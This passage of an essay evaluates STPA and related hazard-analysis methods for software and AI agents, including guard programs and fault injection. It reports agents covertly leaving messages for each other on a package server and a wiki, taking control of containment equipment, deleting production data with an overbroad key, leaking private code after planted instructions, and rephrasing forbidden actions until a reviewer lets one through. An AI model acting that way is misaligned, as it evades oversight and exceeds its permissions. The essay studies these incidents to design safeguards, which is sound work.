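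The superset claim held up here, and STPA gave more detail about why operators might fail. The old model used a single probability for operators failing to recognize that they needed the system or failing to operate it. In the STPA analysis, an operator might be unable to reach a valve because of flooding or radiation, or might follow the wrong procedure and connect the pump to an empty tank. Koivisto doesn't identify any of these as a hazard that the plant had overlooked.

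Koivisto nevertheless concluded that STPA's benefits were too small to justify using it for this kind of risk assessment, which needs probabilities that STPA doesn't supply. FMEA was probably more efficient for single broken components. However, the backup system was a poor showcase for STPA because operators control it entirely by hand. Koivisto expects the method to become more useful as nuclear plants rely more on software.

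Comparing STPA's results with an existing list of hazards can show only that STPA finds hazards engineers already knew about. It would not reveal a hazard that both analyses missed.

Koivisto also noticed that the number of scenarios depends heavily on how readily the analyst merges similar causes. This weakens any comparison based on counting, including the one in Stuttgart. One group might write a separate requirement for the speed sensor on each of a car's four wheels, while another writes a single requirement for all four.

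### Google's pilot

Google reports more impressive results. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot study from *STPA at Google* (Falzone and Thomas, 2021), in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a Google service. Falzone and Thomas estimated that doing the analysis at the start would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. If part-time means half-time, that is a little over one month of an engineer's work for each major incident, which would be well worth the effort.

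But the incidents had evidently already happened when they made this estimate. An engineer who knows that a wrong number once caused an outage will easily recognize that number in a list of possible causes. Google was also judging its own work, and Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

Google's later claims are about incidents that never happened, which are even harder to count. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google's engineers found hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. Klein, in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, says that using the method during design has prevented major incidents. Fixing 300 scenarios would prevent about three outages a year if each had a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, but only about one outage every 33 years if each had a 0.01% chance.

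The flaw in Google's road-closure program is better evidence, because the engineers found it before it caused an incident and anyone can follow the logic. A command to mark a closed road would surely have got lost eventually. Klein and colleagues say that finding the flaw with STPA took 26 engineer-hours, compared with months of work if it had surfaced in the running system. They don't say whether the same engineers would have found it in the same time through ordinary design review.

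### The misnamed cities

Google has also tried CAST, STPA's counterpart for analyzing past accidents. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) compares a CAST analysis with an ordinary root-cause review of the same incident.

Google Maps had imported city names from a US Census dataset for the first time. The dataset passed Google's evaluation, but users then began reporting misnamed cities. Indianapolis, for example, was "Indianapolis city (balance)" in the census data. The Census Bureau uses "balance" in population tables to mean a merged city and county minus the smaller towns inside it that have their own governments.

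This was a failure in a data pipeline. Barroso doesn't mention a machine learning model, though one that read the same names could have had the same problem.

Google's data specialists had checked four states and found no problems, but six other states contained misnamed cities. A random check of four of the 50 states would miss all six 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% would require checking 19 states.

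The root-cause review attributed the failure to an evaluation tool that couldn't detect wrong city names and an import policy that didn't specify how to choose a sample of states. Its recommendations included flagging characters such as parentheses and checking prominent cities such as Indianapolis and Nashville.

For the CAST, Barroso drew a control structure and asked why each group's decisions had made sense to it at the time. The team that set the import policy believed it would catch any problem, because the team's earlier datasets had been uniform across the country. Engineers were slow to undo the import because they didn't know how large the problem was and thought it didn't require a rollback. Responsibility was also split between them and the import team. Barroso (2025), an earlier version of the talk, says the root-cause review had counted the "quick rollback" among the things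 that went well.

The CAST findings are more useful for preparing for a different error. A check for parentheses will catch the next "(balance)", but not a dataset that lists some towns under outdated names. A team that has learned to reconsider its sampling for each new kind of dataset is more likely to catch both.

Barroso overstates the contrast, however, by describing root-cause reviews as purely technical. The review in this case also criticized the import policy and proposed a team to examine important datasets. Barroso could build on its findings when doing the CAST. A second root-cause review with the same extra time might also have found the slow rollback.

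The control structure changed between the two versions of the talk. In 2025 it included program management and a separate evaluation stage. In 2026 it had a dataset import team and geospatial data specialists instead. The changes may be mostly in the labels, but they show how much freedom an analyst has even when the facts of an incident are known.

Mylius describes *From Silos to Systems* (2024), by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, as using case studies of narrow AI systems to show how unsafe control actions found with STPA can lead to losses. Such examples show that analysts can apply STPA to machine learning, but researchers need a comparison to find out whether it uncovers more than a competent team would find without it.

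### Can anyone tell when an analysis is complete?

In 2014, Leveson and colleagues used STPA to reanalyze the aircraft wheel brake example in ARP 4761, an aerospace safety guideline. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary of the result is that STPA identified hazards the guideline's process had omitted, particularly those involving software, people and operations.

Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University in Germany, responded on a mailing list for safety engineers. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), he agreed that the traditional methods were inadequate. They had failed to identify the problems that made a Boeing 777 in 2005 and an Airbus A330 in 2008 pitch up or down without a command from the pilots. But he was wary of generalizing from a reworked example, since critics commonly reply that any doctoral student can improve a method until it does better on one chosen case.

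STPA has also done worse than other methods in such comparisons. In 2010, Daniel Jackson used Alloy, a language for checking software designs, to analyze an example from Leveson's own book, and found things that STPA had not. Jan Sanders, a member of Ladkin's group, then started another kind of analysis and found things that Jackson had apparently missed.

These cases are evidence against the superset claim when it is applied to finished analyses. But Ladkin doesn't say what STPA had missed, so it is hard to judge how much the omissions mattered. Jackson and Sanders also had the advantage of going second and third.

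Ladkin's main complaint about FMEA is that engineers have no way to check whether a finished analysis is adequate. STPA does somewhat better, because a reviewer can go through the commands in the diagram and check whether the analyst considered all four ways each could be unsafe. Mylius defends STPA on similar grounds, arguing that the coverage of an unsystematic method is difficult to verify. But the reviewer can check only the commands and contexts that the analyst wrote down, and an unmodeled coupling is likely to be outside them.

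Some STPA practitioners don't claim that their analyses are complete. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a program that selects training materials about generative AI. Two facilitators and the program's owner each spent about an hour a week on it for four months, roughly 50 hours in total. They called the result accurate but "not exhaustive", which is more believable than a claim to have found every way a system can suffer a loss.

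The results also depend on the analyst. Holthaus reports that Google's first two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure, which takes practice and expert guidance. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. Only about half of those who registered for the first one came, and most people who attended the workshop didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems.

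Defenders respond that organizations should control the quality of the work. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) draw lessons from auditing a government's STPA. They recommend considering training and an experienced facilitator. For projects with serious consequences, they would also require certified practitioners and formal approval from a lead STPA engineer.

This is sensible advice, since any method does badly when untrained people use it. But if defenders blame the analyst for every missed hazard, no result can count against STPA. Successes may also be partly due to the facilitator. A good engineer who spends 50 hours asking several teams how they rely on one another might find many of the same problems without drawing a control structure.

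### What a fair test would need

In a fair test of STPA, analysts would finish and date their work before the incidents happened, or at least before they learned of them, because anyone who has read about the San Francisco blackout will already know to include the power grid.

Waiting for incidents is a poor way to evaluate STPA, because teams usually fix the flaws they find with it. The incidents that do occur are therefore mostly ones the analysis missed, and judging by those alone would make even an excellent analysis look useless.

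A company could avoid this by giving old design documents to analysts who have never heard of the incidents that followed. Some would use STPA and others FMEA, with equal experience and time, and a third group would only interview the engineers. The company could instead choose at random which of its systems get an STPA first, then compare their outages with those of the systems still waiting. Google has written up its outages for years and is extending STPA to more products, so it could do either.

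Judges must then decide which scenarios match which incidents, preferably without knowing which method produced each scenario. They would need a strict rule, because a scenario as vague as "the program receives wrong information" would match the Cloudflare outage, Google's quota cut and many other incidents. They should record separately whether the analysts identified the unsafe command and whether they identified the path that led to it. The analysts have found an unmodeled coupling only if they identified the path, although identifying the command can be enough to prompt a useful safeguard.

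The test would also have to be fairly large. Suppose two methods, applied to the same systems, give these results for 20 incidents:

| | FMEA anticipated it | FMEA missed it |
|---|---|---|
| STPA anticipated it | 6 | 6 |
| STPA missed it | 2 | 6 |

STPA anticipated 12 incidents and FMEA eight, but this is weak evidence that STPA is better. Only the eight incidents that one method anticipated and the other missed help to compare them. STPA anticipated six of those and FMEA two. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time. With 60 incidents in the same proportions, the split would be 18 to six, and the probability would fall to about 2%.

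Some organizations may already be collecting part of the evidence. Thomas and Young suggest recording the value of each STPA result and what the problem would have cost to fix later. They report that the US Air Force took one or two weeks to follow their steps before flight tests of an aircraft flown by AI. Outsiders could compare such records with later events if the records are dated and the organization also publishes the incidents its analysts did not anticipate.

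## Can STPA anticipate couplings for AI agents?

Although designers can't list all of an agent's inputs, STPA may still suit agents, because the analyst starts with what must not happen.

Suppose the grocery shop's agent has access to each supplier's confidential prices. An analyst can write the constraint "supplier prices must not leave the shop" before anyone decides which tools the agent will have. If the shop later connects the agent to a chat program, the constraint already applies.

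Somebody still has to enforce the constraint. The shop might install a program that blocks any email containing a supplier's price. If the agent then searches the web for yogurt "cheaper than 0.84 wholesale", the search company receives the price in the query. The analyst stated the right constraint, but the program enforced it only for email, and few people think of a search engine as a way to send information out.

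### A calendar agent and a medical appointment

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a loss and uses STPA to derive rules that a program can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. The user adds a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment, even though there is no attacker and all three tools work.

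Doshi and colleagues anticipate such a leak by listing the people the agent affects, asking what each of them values, and defining a loss for each value. The user values privacy, and the other participants value hearing about changes in time. An agent that never sent email would keep the appointment private but leave Bob waiting in an empty room at noon. The agent must therefore leave private information out of its emails unless the user authorizes sharing it, and must promptly tell every participant about a change.

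A program can't check for "private information" without a definition, so Doshi and colleagues translate the requirements into a data-flow rule and a tool-order rule:

1. The details of an event are private to anyone who isn't attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. An email must leave out whatever is private to its recipient.
2. Directly after each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every other participant.

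A separate program would intercept every tool call before it runs, so safety would not depend on the agent following its instructions. The program could respond in four ways.

| Type of rule | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the call | Private data is about to go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a call | Each participant must get an email after a change |
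| Allowlist | Permits the call without asking | The first email to each participant after a change |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | The email would include private information |

These rules work even if nothing in the system detects that the appointment is embarrassing. A language model that screened outgoing email might miss that, especially if the calendar entry gave only a doctor's name. The data-flow rule gives a visit to the dentist the same protection.

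The rules can also be stricter than anyone wants. The agent chose 3 p.m. because the private appointment was at noon. Read literally, the data-flow rule makes the new time private too, while the tool-order rule requires the agent to send it to Bob. The user can settle the conflict by approving the email, but Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests stop paying attention to them.

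### What the check in Alloy covers

Doshi and colleagues then described the agent and its rules in Alloy, the language Daniel Jackson had used to check Leveson's example. Alloy's software tries every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen limit and looks for one that breaks a rule. It quickly found sequences that put private data into an email when the rules were not enforced, but found none when they were. With the rules enforced, the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants.

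This is stronger evidence than a few hundred test conversations would be, because it covers every sequence within the limit, whatever the language model does. But the result holds only "with the given tools". Three tools allow 120 sequences of up to four calls. Adding a tool that posts the user's status on a team web page raises the total to 340, and the old check covers none of the 220 that use the new tool. The agent could then post "at the clinic until 1" without sending any email, so the rule that enforced the privacy requirement would not apply, even though the requirement would still make sense.

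The check also covers a description of the agent rather than the running software. It assumes that each tool works as described and that all data is labeled correctly. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept the calls.

They deliberately chose a narrow agent. They consider general-purpose agents hard to secure because precise requirements are difficult to state for such a wide range of tasks. This is a serious limitation, since the agents in the OpenAI and PocketOS incidents could write and run code, and a program can do almost anything its permissions allow.

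### Blocking everything except what the agent needs

One response is to block everything by default and permit only named channels. The shop's analyst then doesn't have to anticipate web search, because the agent can't search until somebody allows it.

A permitted channel may do more than people expect, though, as OpenAI's package server did.

One permitted service can also offer several ways to leave a message. OpenAI's agents wrote their first message board in files. After OpenAI rebuilt the server, the agents put messages in directory names. OpenAI also describes agents writing messages into web addresses that a shared index page stored. Blocking file uploads would have stopped only the first board, whereas the constraint "agents must not exchange messages" rules out all three methods.

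Doshi and colleagues offer a partial answer by proposing that every tool carry labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A program could then stop private data from reaching any tool labeled as able to write to the outside world, including tools added later. This would make enforcement almost as general as the constraint. The labels would go into the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, which currently has only a few optional labels.

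But someone has to label the tools correctly. The shop would probably label its search engine "read-only", and an engineer who thinks of a package server as a place to download software might label it "read-only" too. Doshi and colleagues expect companies to trust the labels on their own tools and to need certification or other safeguards for outside tools.

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) cites an extreme example of a misleading label, a function called "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. The PocketOS domain key was a less extreme case. Safety engineers treat human error as something they can manage but never eliminate, and the paper draws on that view to argue that designers should work on an unreliable agent's surroundings as well as on the agent itself. The paper proposes research and reports no experiment, so it gives reasons to try this approach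 but doesn't measure how well it works.

They also point out that harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. A rule against targeting civilians may not stop an agent that carries out "look" and "shoot" as separate actions. They suggest adding a step in which the agent considers the combined consequences of all its planned actions, or a second agent watches for dangerous combinations.

Such a review might catch a combination that no rule covers, but it is less dependable than a fixed rule. Bellay and colleagues themselves describe how an agent can reject a forbidden action, then rephrase it until one version gets through. If a reviewer misses 1% of attempts, independently, an agent that tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A fixed rule blocks the hundredth attempt as reliably as the first, if somebody thought to write it. Designers could sensibly use fixed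 rules for the harms they have identified and a reviewer for the rest.

### What the diagram leaves out

STPA's control structure shows which parts of a system control which others, and an agent can change those relationships without a designer's involvement. An April 2026 diagram of OpenAI's test environment would presumably have shown the package server supplying software to the agents. By late June the agents controlled the server, which was part of the equipment meant to contain them, so the April diagram would no longer have described the system.

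An analyst can also draw a shared resource as a passive object or leave it out to keep the diagram readable. Either choice hides the channels that the resource creates between agents. If 1,000 agents can each write to and read from one server, there are 999,000 one-way channels between pairs of them. The analyst doesn't have to examine every pair, and only needs to ask who can write to the server and who can read what they write.

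*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the dated analysis that a fair test of STPA requires. It appeared in June, when OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes for weeks but the public didn't yet know. It analyzes a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public documents.

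Several of their eight hazards fit what happened at OpenAI. In one, the agent has more permissions than its task requires, and in another, it acts faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. They also list an unsafe control action in which the safety team shuts the agent down only after it has done harm. Where public documents gave a figure, people reviewed flagged activity about 30 minutes after it ended. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a review on that schedule could have helped only with the repairs.

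Carlucci and colleagues also used STECA, a related method that checks early design documents for missing controllers and feedback. They found that the published policies name an executive who can authorize temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict its use. Someone may have that authority without being named in public documents. The gap is still worth closing, because OpenAI staff who traced a security alert to the message board in June advised that the test didn't need to stop.

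However, none of the paper's eight hazards or 35 types of loss scenario specifically concerns agents sending each other messages. Its summary of public documents does mention the risk that models will discover unmonitored channels and use them to get around restrictions on individual agents. The STPA diagram has three controllers (the safety team, a software engineer and the agent) and one controlled process, the company's code, so it has no box for a shared server.

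A third method in the paper, FRAM, looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. Its diagram shows the company's infrastructure as a stable background that supplies things to the agent and receives nothing from it, so an analyst tracing its lines would not have come across an agent leaving a note on a server.

Carlucci and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and warn that other analysts would plausibly produce different diagrams and hazards. They also studied everyday coding, while OpenAI's worst trouble arose in cybersecurity tests. Someone with the company's real network plans might well have included the package server in the diagram. Even so, a capable team had the relevant warning in its notes and lost it during simplification.

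An analyst can do better, as Mylius did in 2025 by listing an agent's use of file storage to carry information over as unsafe. About a year later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left notes on a shared server.

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts a table of prompts for AI-specific causes. One describes an AI that complies with commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. This is useful because an analyst used to brakes and valves might assume that a working shutdown command shuts the system down. But the table covers a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains AI. It excludes interactions among several agents and between separate AI systems, so it doesn't cover couplings like OpenAI's message board.

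Barrett and colleagues say that no hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard. They answer the objection that STPA is pointless for an AI too powerful for anyone to control by arguing that if an analyst can't draw a control structure that would work, the designers have learned that they should not build the system. The same reasoning applies to smaller decisions. A team shouldn't start a test if nobody can say how they would know that the test machine is offline.

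### Five incidents in hindsight

The table below applies this kind of analysis to past incidents. A competent analyst would probably have listed each hazard in advance but might have missed the path that led to it.

| Incident | Hazard | Path the analyst might have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | An agent attacks a real organization during a test | A misunderstanding with a partner leaves the test machines online |
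| GitHub leak | An agent publishes private code | Text that the agent reads contains instructions to publish it |
| PocketOS deletion | An agent deletes production data | A key for managing domains can also delete data |
| OpenAI's package server | Agents that should work alone exchange messages | Agents can leave files on a server meant for installing software |
| German wiki | Agents that should work alone exchange messages | Agents can leave text on somebody else's website |

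These hazards are easy to list without STPA. Anyone who gives an agent access to a database already worries that it will delete something. Listing a hazard becomes useful if it leads to a safeguard that works even when the analyst has missed how the hazard could arise.

Anthropic's tests are the best case for STPA. An analyst would ask what feedback the company gets to confirm that the machines are offline, and would find that nobody was checking. A connection test before each run would then have revealed the problem, even if no one had imagined the misunderstanding behind it. The test doesn't depend on knowing that a fictional target would share a real company's name, which took hindsight.

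Doshi and colleagues cite the GitHub case, in which an agent read sensitive files from a private code repository and then published their contents. A rule against moving data from private repositories to public ones would have blocked the leak, even if the rule's author had never heard of planted instructions. Such a rule is practical because the company knows which repositories are private, but it is easier to write after someone has described the leak.

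The PocketOS deletion was harder to prevent at its source. To enforce "an agent working on the test copy must not delete production data", an analyst had to know which keys the agent could find and what each one could do. A search of the files would have found the key, but its owner believed it was for domains, so only the hosting company or a careful test could have revealed everything it could do. An analyst who identified the hazard but not its causes could still have required a recent backup stored somewhere else, which would have helped no matter what deleted the data.

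OpenAI could have recognized the hazard in advance, because it meant most of its agents to work in isolation. Carlucci and colleagues also quote Anthropic conceding in an April 2026 document that "models will discover unmonitored channels". It was much harder to foresee that agents could leave messages on a software server, and that they would do so.

By early July this was no longer hard, because some of OpenAI's staff knew about the message board. After the server failed, the security staff removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route to administrator access and rebuilt the server. A reviewer who started from the constraint would also have asked whether agents could still leave each other messages. The leaders in charge of the repair lacked feedback, a gap that analysts using STPA check for.

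The German wiki is the hardest case. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another group of OpenAI's agents used the site as a message board earlier in the year. Any website that stores what visitors write could serve the same purpose, so an analyst can't list them all. OpenAI could enforce the constraint at its own boundary by stopping the agents from sending anything to outside sites, but they could not then run a web search. OpenAI also did not disclose the agents' use of the wiki for weeks, so analysts elsewhere could not learn from it.

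### Can language models keep the analysis up to date?

An STPA of an agent goes out of date whenever someone adds a tool, changes a permission or upgrades the model. Each of Google's analyses took weeks of engineering work, which is too slow for a team that changes its agent every week. Language models might make repeated analysis practical.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. The model could work through all the losses in a few minutes for under two dollars.

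One hazard was that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions, which Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated without the analysis. Finding it was useful because it raises the question of how the app would get information about a storm or a closed path. Other entries are less useful, such as "System lacks a centralized dashboard", which describes a missing tool rather than a dangerous state. The list also has 50 hazards, far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend.

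The model's fee is also small compared with the cost of a reviewer's time. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 1,159 hazards, the review would take 97 hours. Reviewing the merged list of 50 would take about four hours, but the reviewer would then depend on the model having merged the hazards sensibly. Hong and colleagues explored safeguards for only three of the 50 and analyzed one control action in detail.

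They acknowledge that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable, that developers may rely on the model too much, and that people without safety training may do superficial work. Their evidence is a single worked example, with no comparison against experts or later incidents. It shows that a model can produce a long list of possible hazards with little effort, but not that the list includes the hazards that matter.

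Carlucci and colleagues had the same trouble with volume. A language model wrote about 250 loss scenarios for their seven control actions, and they found these far too detailed to use. A second instance of the model then grouped the scenarios into general types. They warn that using a language model this way can skew which scenarios people consider.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that keeps a language model from skipping any of the four types of unsafe control action. The model proposes the control structure, and ordinary code then creates four blanks for every command, one for each type. The model must fill in each blank or explain why that type doesn't apply. However, it can still leave a controller or command out of the control structure, and the code doesn't create blanks for missing commands.

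Researchers tried five companies' models on a car's emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. With at most four per command, Sonnet 4's diagrams must have averaged at least 46 commands, while GPT-4o's could have averaged as few as 11 or 12. A company could change its safety analysis a great deal just by switching models, though a longer list isn't necessarily better.

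Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyze itself, which they call *meta-STPA*. They had written 21 principles for a good analysis, such as not inventing safety standards, and eight for running the tool, such as logging every call to the model. They then counted how many of these principles appeared in the models' analyses of the tool's design. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 and all eight. GPT-4o and its smaller version covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight.

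Newer models seem to be more thorough, but these scores are weak evidence that they find hidden dependencies. A program measured coverage by searching for keywords, so an analysis could score a point without containing anything useful. The models' prompt also contained all 29 principles, so their appearance in the output is less impressive. Still, the models' coverage didn't come entirely from the prompt, since the GPT-4o pair covered six of the eight operating principles when it received none of them. An earlier trial had suggested that coverage jumped to the maximum only with the full set of principles, but Tetteh and colleagues report that the jump disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings.

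For routine use, an engineer would want to see only what changed since the last analysis. This is difficult because a model may describe the same hazard in different words each time. When Tetteh and colleagues compared analyses from different models, the match rate for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints was 43 to 61 percentage points lower when they matched words than when they compared meanings. An engineer who reran the analysis after adding one tool could face a long list of "new" hazards that are mostly old ones reworded.

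A bigger obstacle is that the model may receive an incomplete description of the system. If it covers only agents downloading software from a package server, the model may overlook what they can upload. Access to the server's actual permissions would help, much as Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code bug once it had the related repositories. An ordinary program could list who can write to each shared service and who can read what was written, and update the list whenever the settings change. That list could have revealed the coupling through the package server before the first note appeared. It would not have included the German wiki, because somebody else controlled its permissions.

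## What limits the damage from couplings that analysis misses?

Organizations can limit the harm from dependencies they miss by checking data as it arrives, breaking dependencies on purpose to see what happens, removing connections they don't need, and keeping a bad change from reaching everything at once. They will miss some. For example, a company can't list every website where its agents might leave a note, and a hospital can't inspect every change inside a scanner's software.

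### Checking data as it arrives

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google checks the data it feeds to its models. According to Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, the checks covered petabytes of data every day, and Google publicly released the library behind them.

The library, TensorFlow Data Validation, computes statistics from past data and proposes a schema. TensorFlow's user guide describes this schema as "best-effort", and engineers are expected to correct it. The software then tests new data against the schema. It can also check for *drift*, a change between one batch of data and the next, and for *training-serving skew*, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use (TensorFlow, 2018).

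For a field with a limited set of values, the software can measure a change as

*d* = max |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of value *i* in the two sets of data. In words, *d* is the largest change in any one value's share, and an engineer chooses how large it may get before the software raises an alarm.

Suppose the grocery shop had used this check, with a threshold of 0.10, when the till began rounding exported prices to the nearest ten cents. These invented figures show two ways to set it up:

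| Field the software compares | Shares before the update | Shares after the update | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 6% at 1.99, 1% at 2.00 | 0% at 1.99, 7% at 2.00 | 0.06 |
| Last digit of the price | 70% nine, 20% zero, 10% five | 100% zero | 0.80 |

The check on full prices passes if no other price's share moved by more than six points. The check on last digits raises an alarm at once, but somebody had to decide to add it. An engineer who knew that the model relied on prices ending in 99 might have thought to add it without knowing anything about the till.

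A fixed threshold suits large files better than a statistical test does. With a million rows in each file, an increase in a value's share from 10% to 10.1% is more than two standard errors, so a significance test would flag it even though the change is too small to matter to most models.

Comparing each day only with the day before misses slow changes. If a value's share grows by one percentage point a day, *d* stays at 0.01, but a comparison with the training data passes the threshold on the eleventh day. The software also treats past data as correct. If the shop had installed it a month after the till's update, the schema might have recorded that every price ends in zero, and the alarm would have sounded when somebody fixed the rounding.

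*Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes a similar tool from Amazon. It reports that many data sources have no schema, and warns that programs commonly fill in missing entries with default values, which can change a model's predictions. Engineers may see less need to check files from their own company. After its November outage, Cloudflare promised to check the configuration files its own programs generate as strictly as customer input.

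### Breaking a dependency on purpose

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately cut or corrupt a dependency and watch what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that waiting for faults to occur isn't enough, because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study in a live system. Some companies do inject faults into live systems, under controlled conditions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces this practice, called *chaos engineering*, to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures on purpose.

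Fault injection can reveal dependencies that nobody listed. If the grocery shop deliberately withheld its sales forecast one Friday, the assistant manager would soon ask why the staffing spreadsheet was empty, and the model's owners would learn that the spreadsheet uses the forecast.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, placed a program between AI agents and their tools. The program could return an error, corrupt or delay a tool's answer, or never reply. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they had GPT-4o sort 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source tool projects. About 14,800 threads described failures, and 70% of those failures were explicit errors.

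They then gave 25 tasks to agents built from two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and three harnesses. Another language model scored the results.

| | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Average task score, out of 10 | 8.08 | 3.23 |
| Runs completed, smaller model | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Runs completed, larger model | 96.9% | 91.1% |

The score fell by 60%, but the agents still finished more than nine runs in ten. A company that monitored only whether its agents finished would have seen just a slight dip. Part of the fall in quality was unavoidable, because 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent and an agent can't look up a fact with a tool that never works. An agent in that position should report that it couldn't do the task.

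Some agents answered from memory instead of using their tools. In one run, an agent did every unit conversion without the converter, and the judge gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Agents answered from memory in 27 of 450 runs with faults and 21 of 450 without, so faults were not the main cause. But this behavior makes an agent's answers a poor guide to whether its tools are working.

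The larger model did not keep a greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, though the uncertainty was wide enough to hide a modest difference. The choice of harness may matter more. After a failure, one harness usually switched to another tool, while the other two more often stopped using tools and answered. Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence on harnesses suggestive, partly because the harnesses made different numbers of tool calls and so encountered different numbers of faults.

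The faults in the study came from public bug reports, which overrepresent problems that persist and are easy to reproduce. Temporary and intermittent faults made up only 9 of the 1,905 that occurred. The study also left out changes to a tool's data format, like the new codes in the Boston hospital. Fault injection tests what happens when a dependency fails, but OpenAI's package server was working when it carried messages between agents.

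### Removing the path

Cutting a connection limits damage even if nobody has imagined what might pass through it. In the shared-memory experiment, for example, giving each agent a private store stopped the agents from trading answers.

A company that can't give each agent a separate server can still divide the agents into groups that each share one. Splitting 1,000 agents evenly among 50 servers cuts the number of one-way channels between agents from 999,000 to 19,000, and a note left on one server can reach at most 19 other agents directly.

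Narrow permissions also limit the damage a single agent can do, as a key restricted to web domains would have at PocketOS, but they make the agent less useful.

Separate parts may also still share something, and a small overlap can undo most of the benefit. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams. In one of their examples, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. From a test of 1,000 encounters, they estimate that the three sensors miss a pedestrian 1, 2 and 3 times in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about

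(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

If heavy spray from a truck blinds two sensors together in one encounter out of 10,000, the chance of a miss rises to about 11 in 100,000, ten times higher, although each sensor's own record barely changes. Werling and colleagues assume independent sensor failures only for a first estimate.

### Releasing changes in stages

On the morning of December 5, 2025, Cloudflare's engineers released one change gradually and another all at once (Cloudflare, 2025). The first change let their firewall inspect larger requests, in response to a newly disclosed flaw in a popular web programming tool. During the gradual release, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the testing tool, so the engineers switched it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This second change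 triggered a 25-minute outage that affected 28% of Cloudflare's traffic.

That is equivalent to losing the whole network for seven minutes. If the change had first gone to 1% of the network and an automatic check had reversed it after five minutes, the equivalent loss would have been less than one second, even if nobody knew about the bug.

Cloudflare now runs independent copies of some services for different groups of customers. For example, changes to Workers, its service for running customers' programs, reach customers on the free plan first and the most critical groups last. The company started more than 50 of these rollouts in one week.

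A problem that appears only at scale can go unnoticed in a small first stage of a rollout. Suppose the agents for the invented fleet of 500 robotaxis can answer 30 requests a minute, and a software update raises each car's chance of asking for help from 2% to 9% a minute. With the update on 50 cars, the fleet sends 13.5 requests a minute, and the agents answer as quickly as before. The queue starts to grow only when about 57% of the cars have the update. An operator that monitors only waiting times would see nothing wrong at the first stage, but it could detect the problem by counting requests per car, which would more than quadruple in the updated cars.

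A company can introduce a change in stages only if it controls the change. A hospital could install a new version of a scanner's software on one machine first, but a power failure can affect every machine at once. For such events, a company needs a fallback that works without outside help. Cloudflare's teams now decide service by service whether a system that has lost its data should let traffic through or block it. Letting visitors through unchecked makes sense for a bot filter but would be a bad choice for a login check.

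### Can a defense create a coupling?

Each defense adds parts, and those parts have dependencies too. The robotaxis' request for confirmation made one car wait on another, Cloudflare's error-reporting tools took processor time from customers' traffic, and Google's delay before quota cuts let a bad number go unnoticed for weeks because the system gave no warning of the pending cut.

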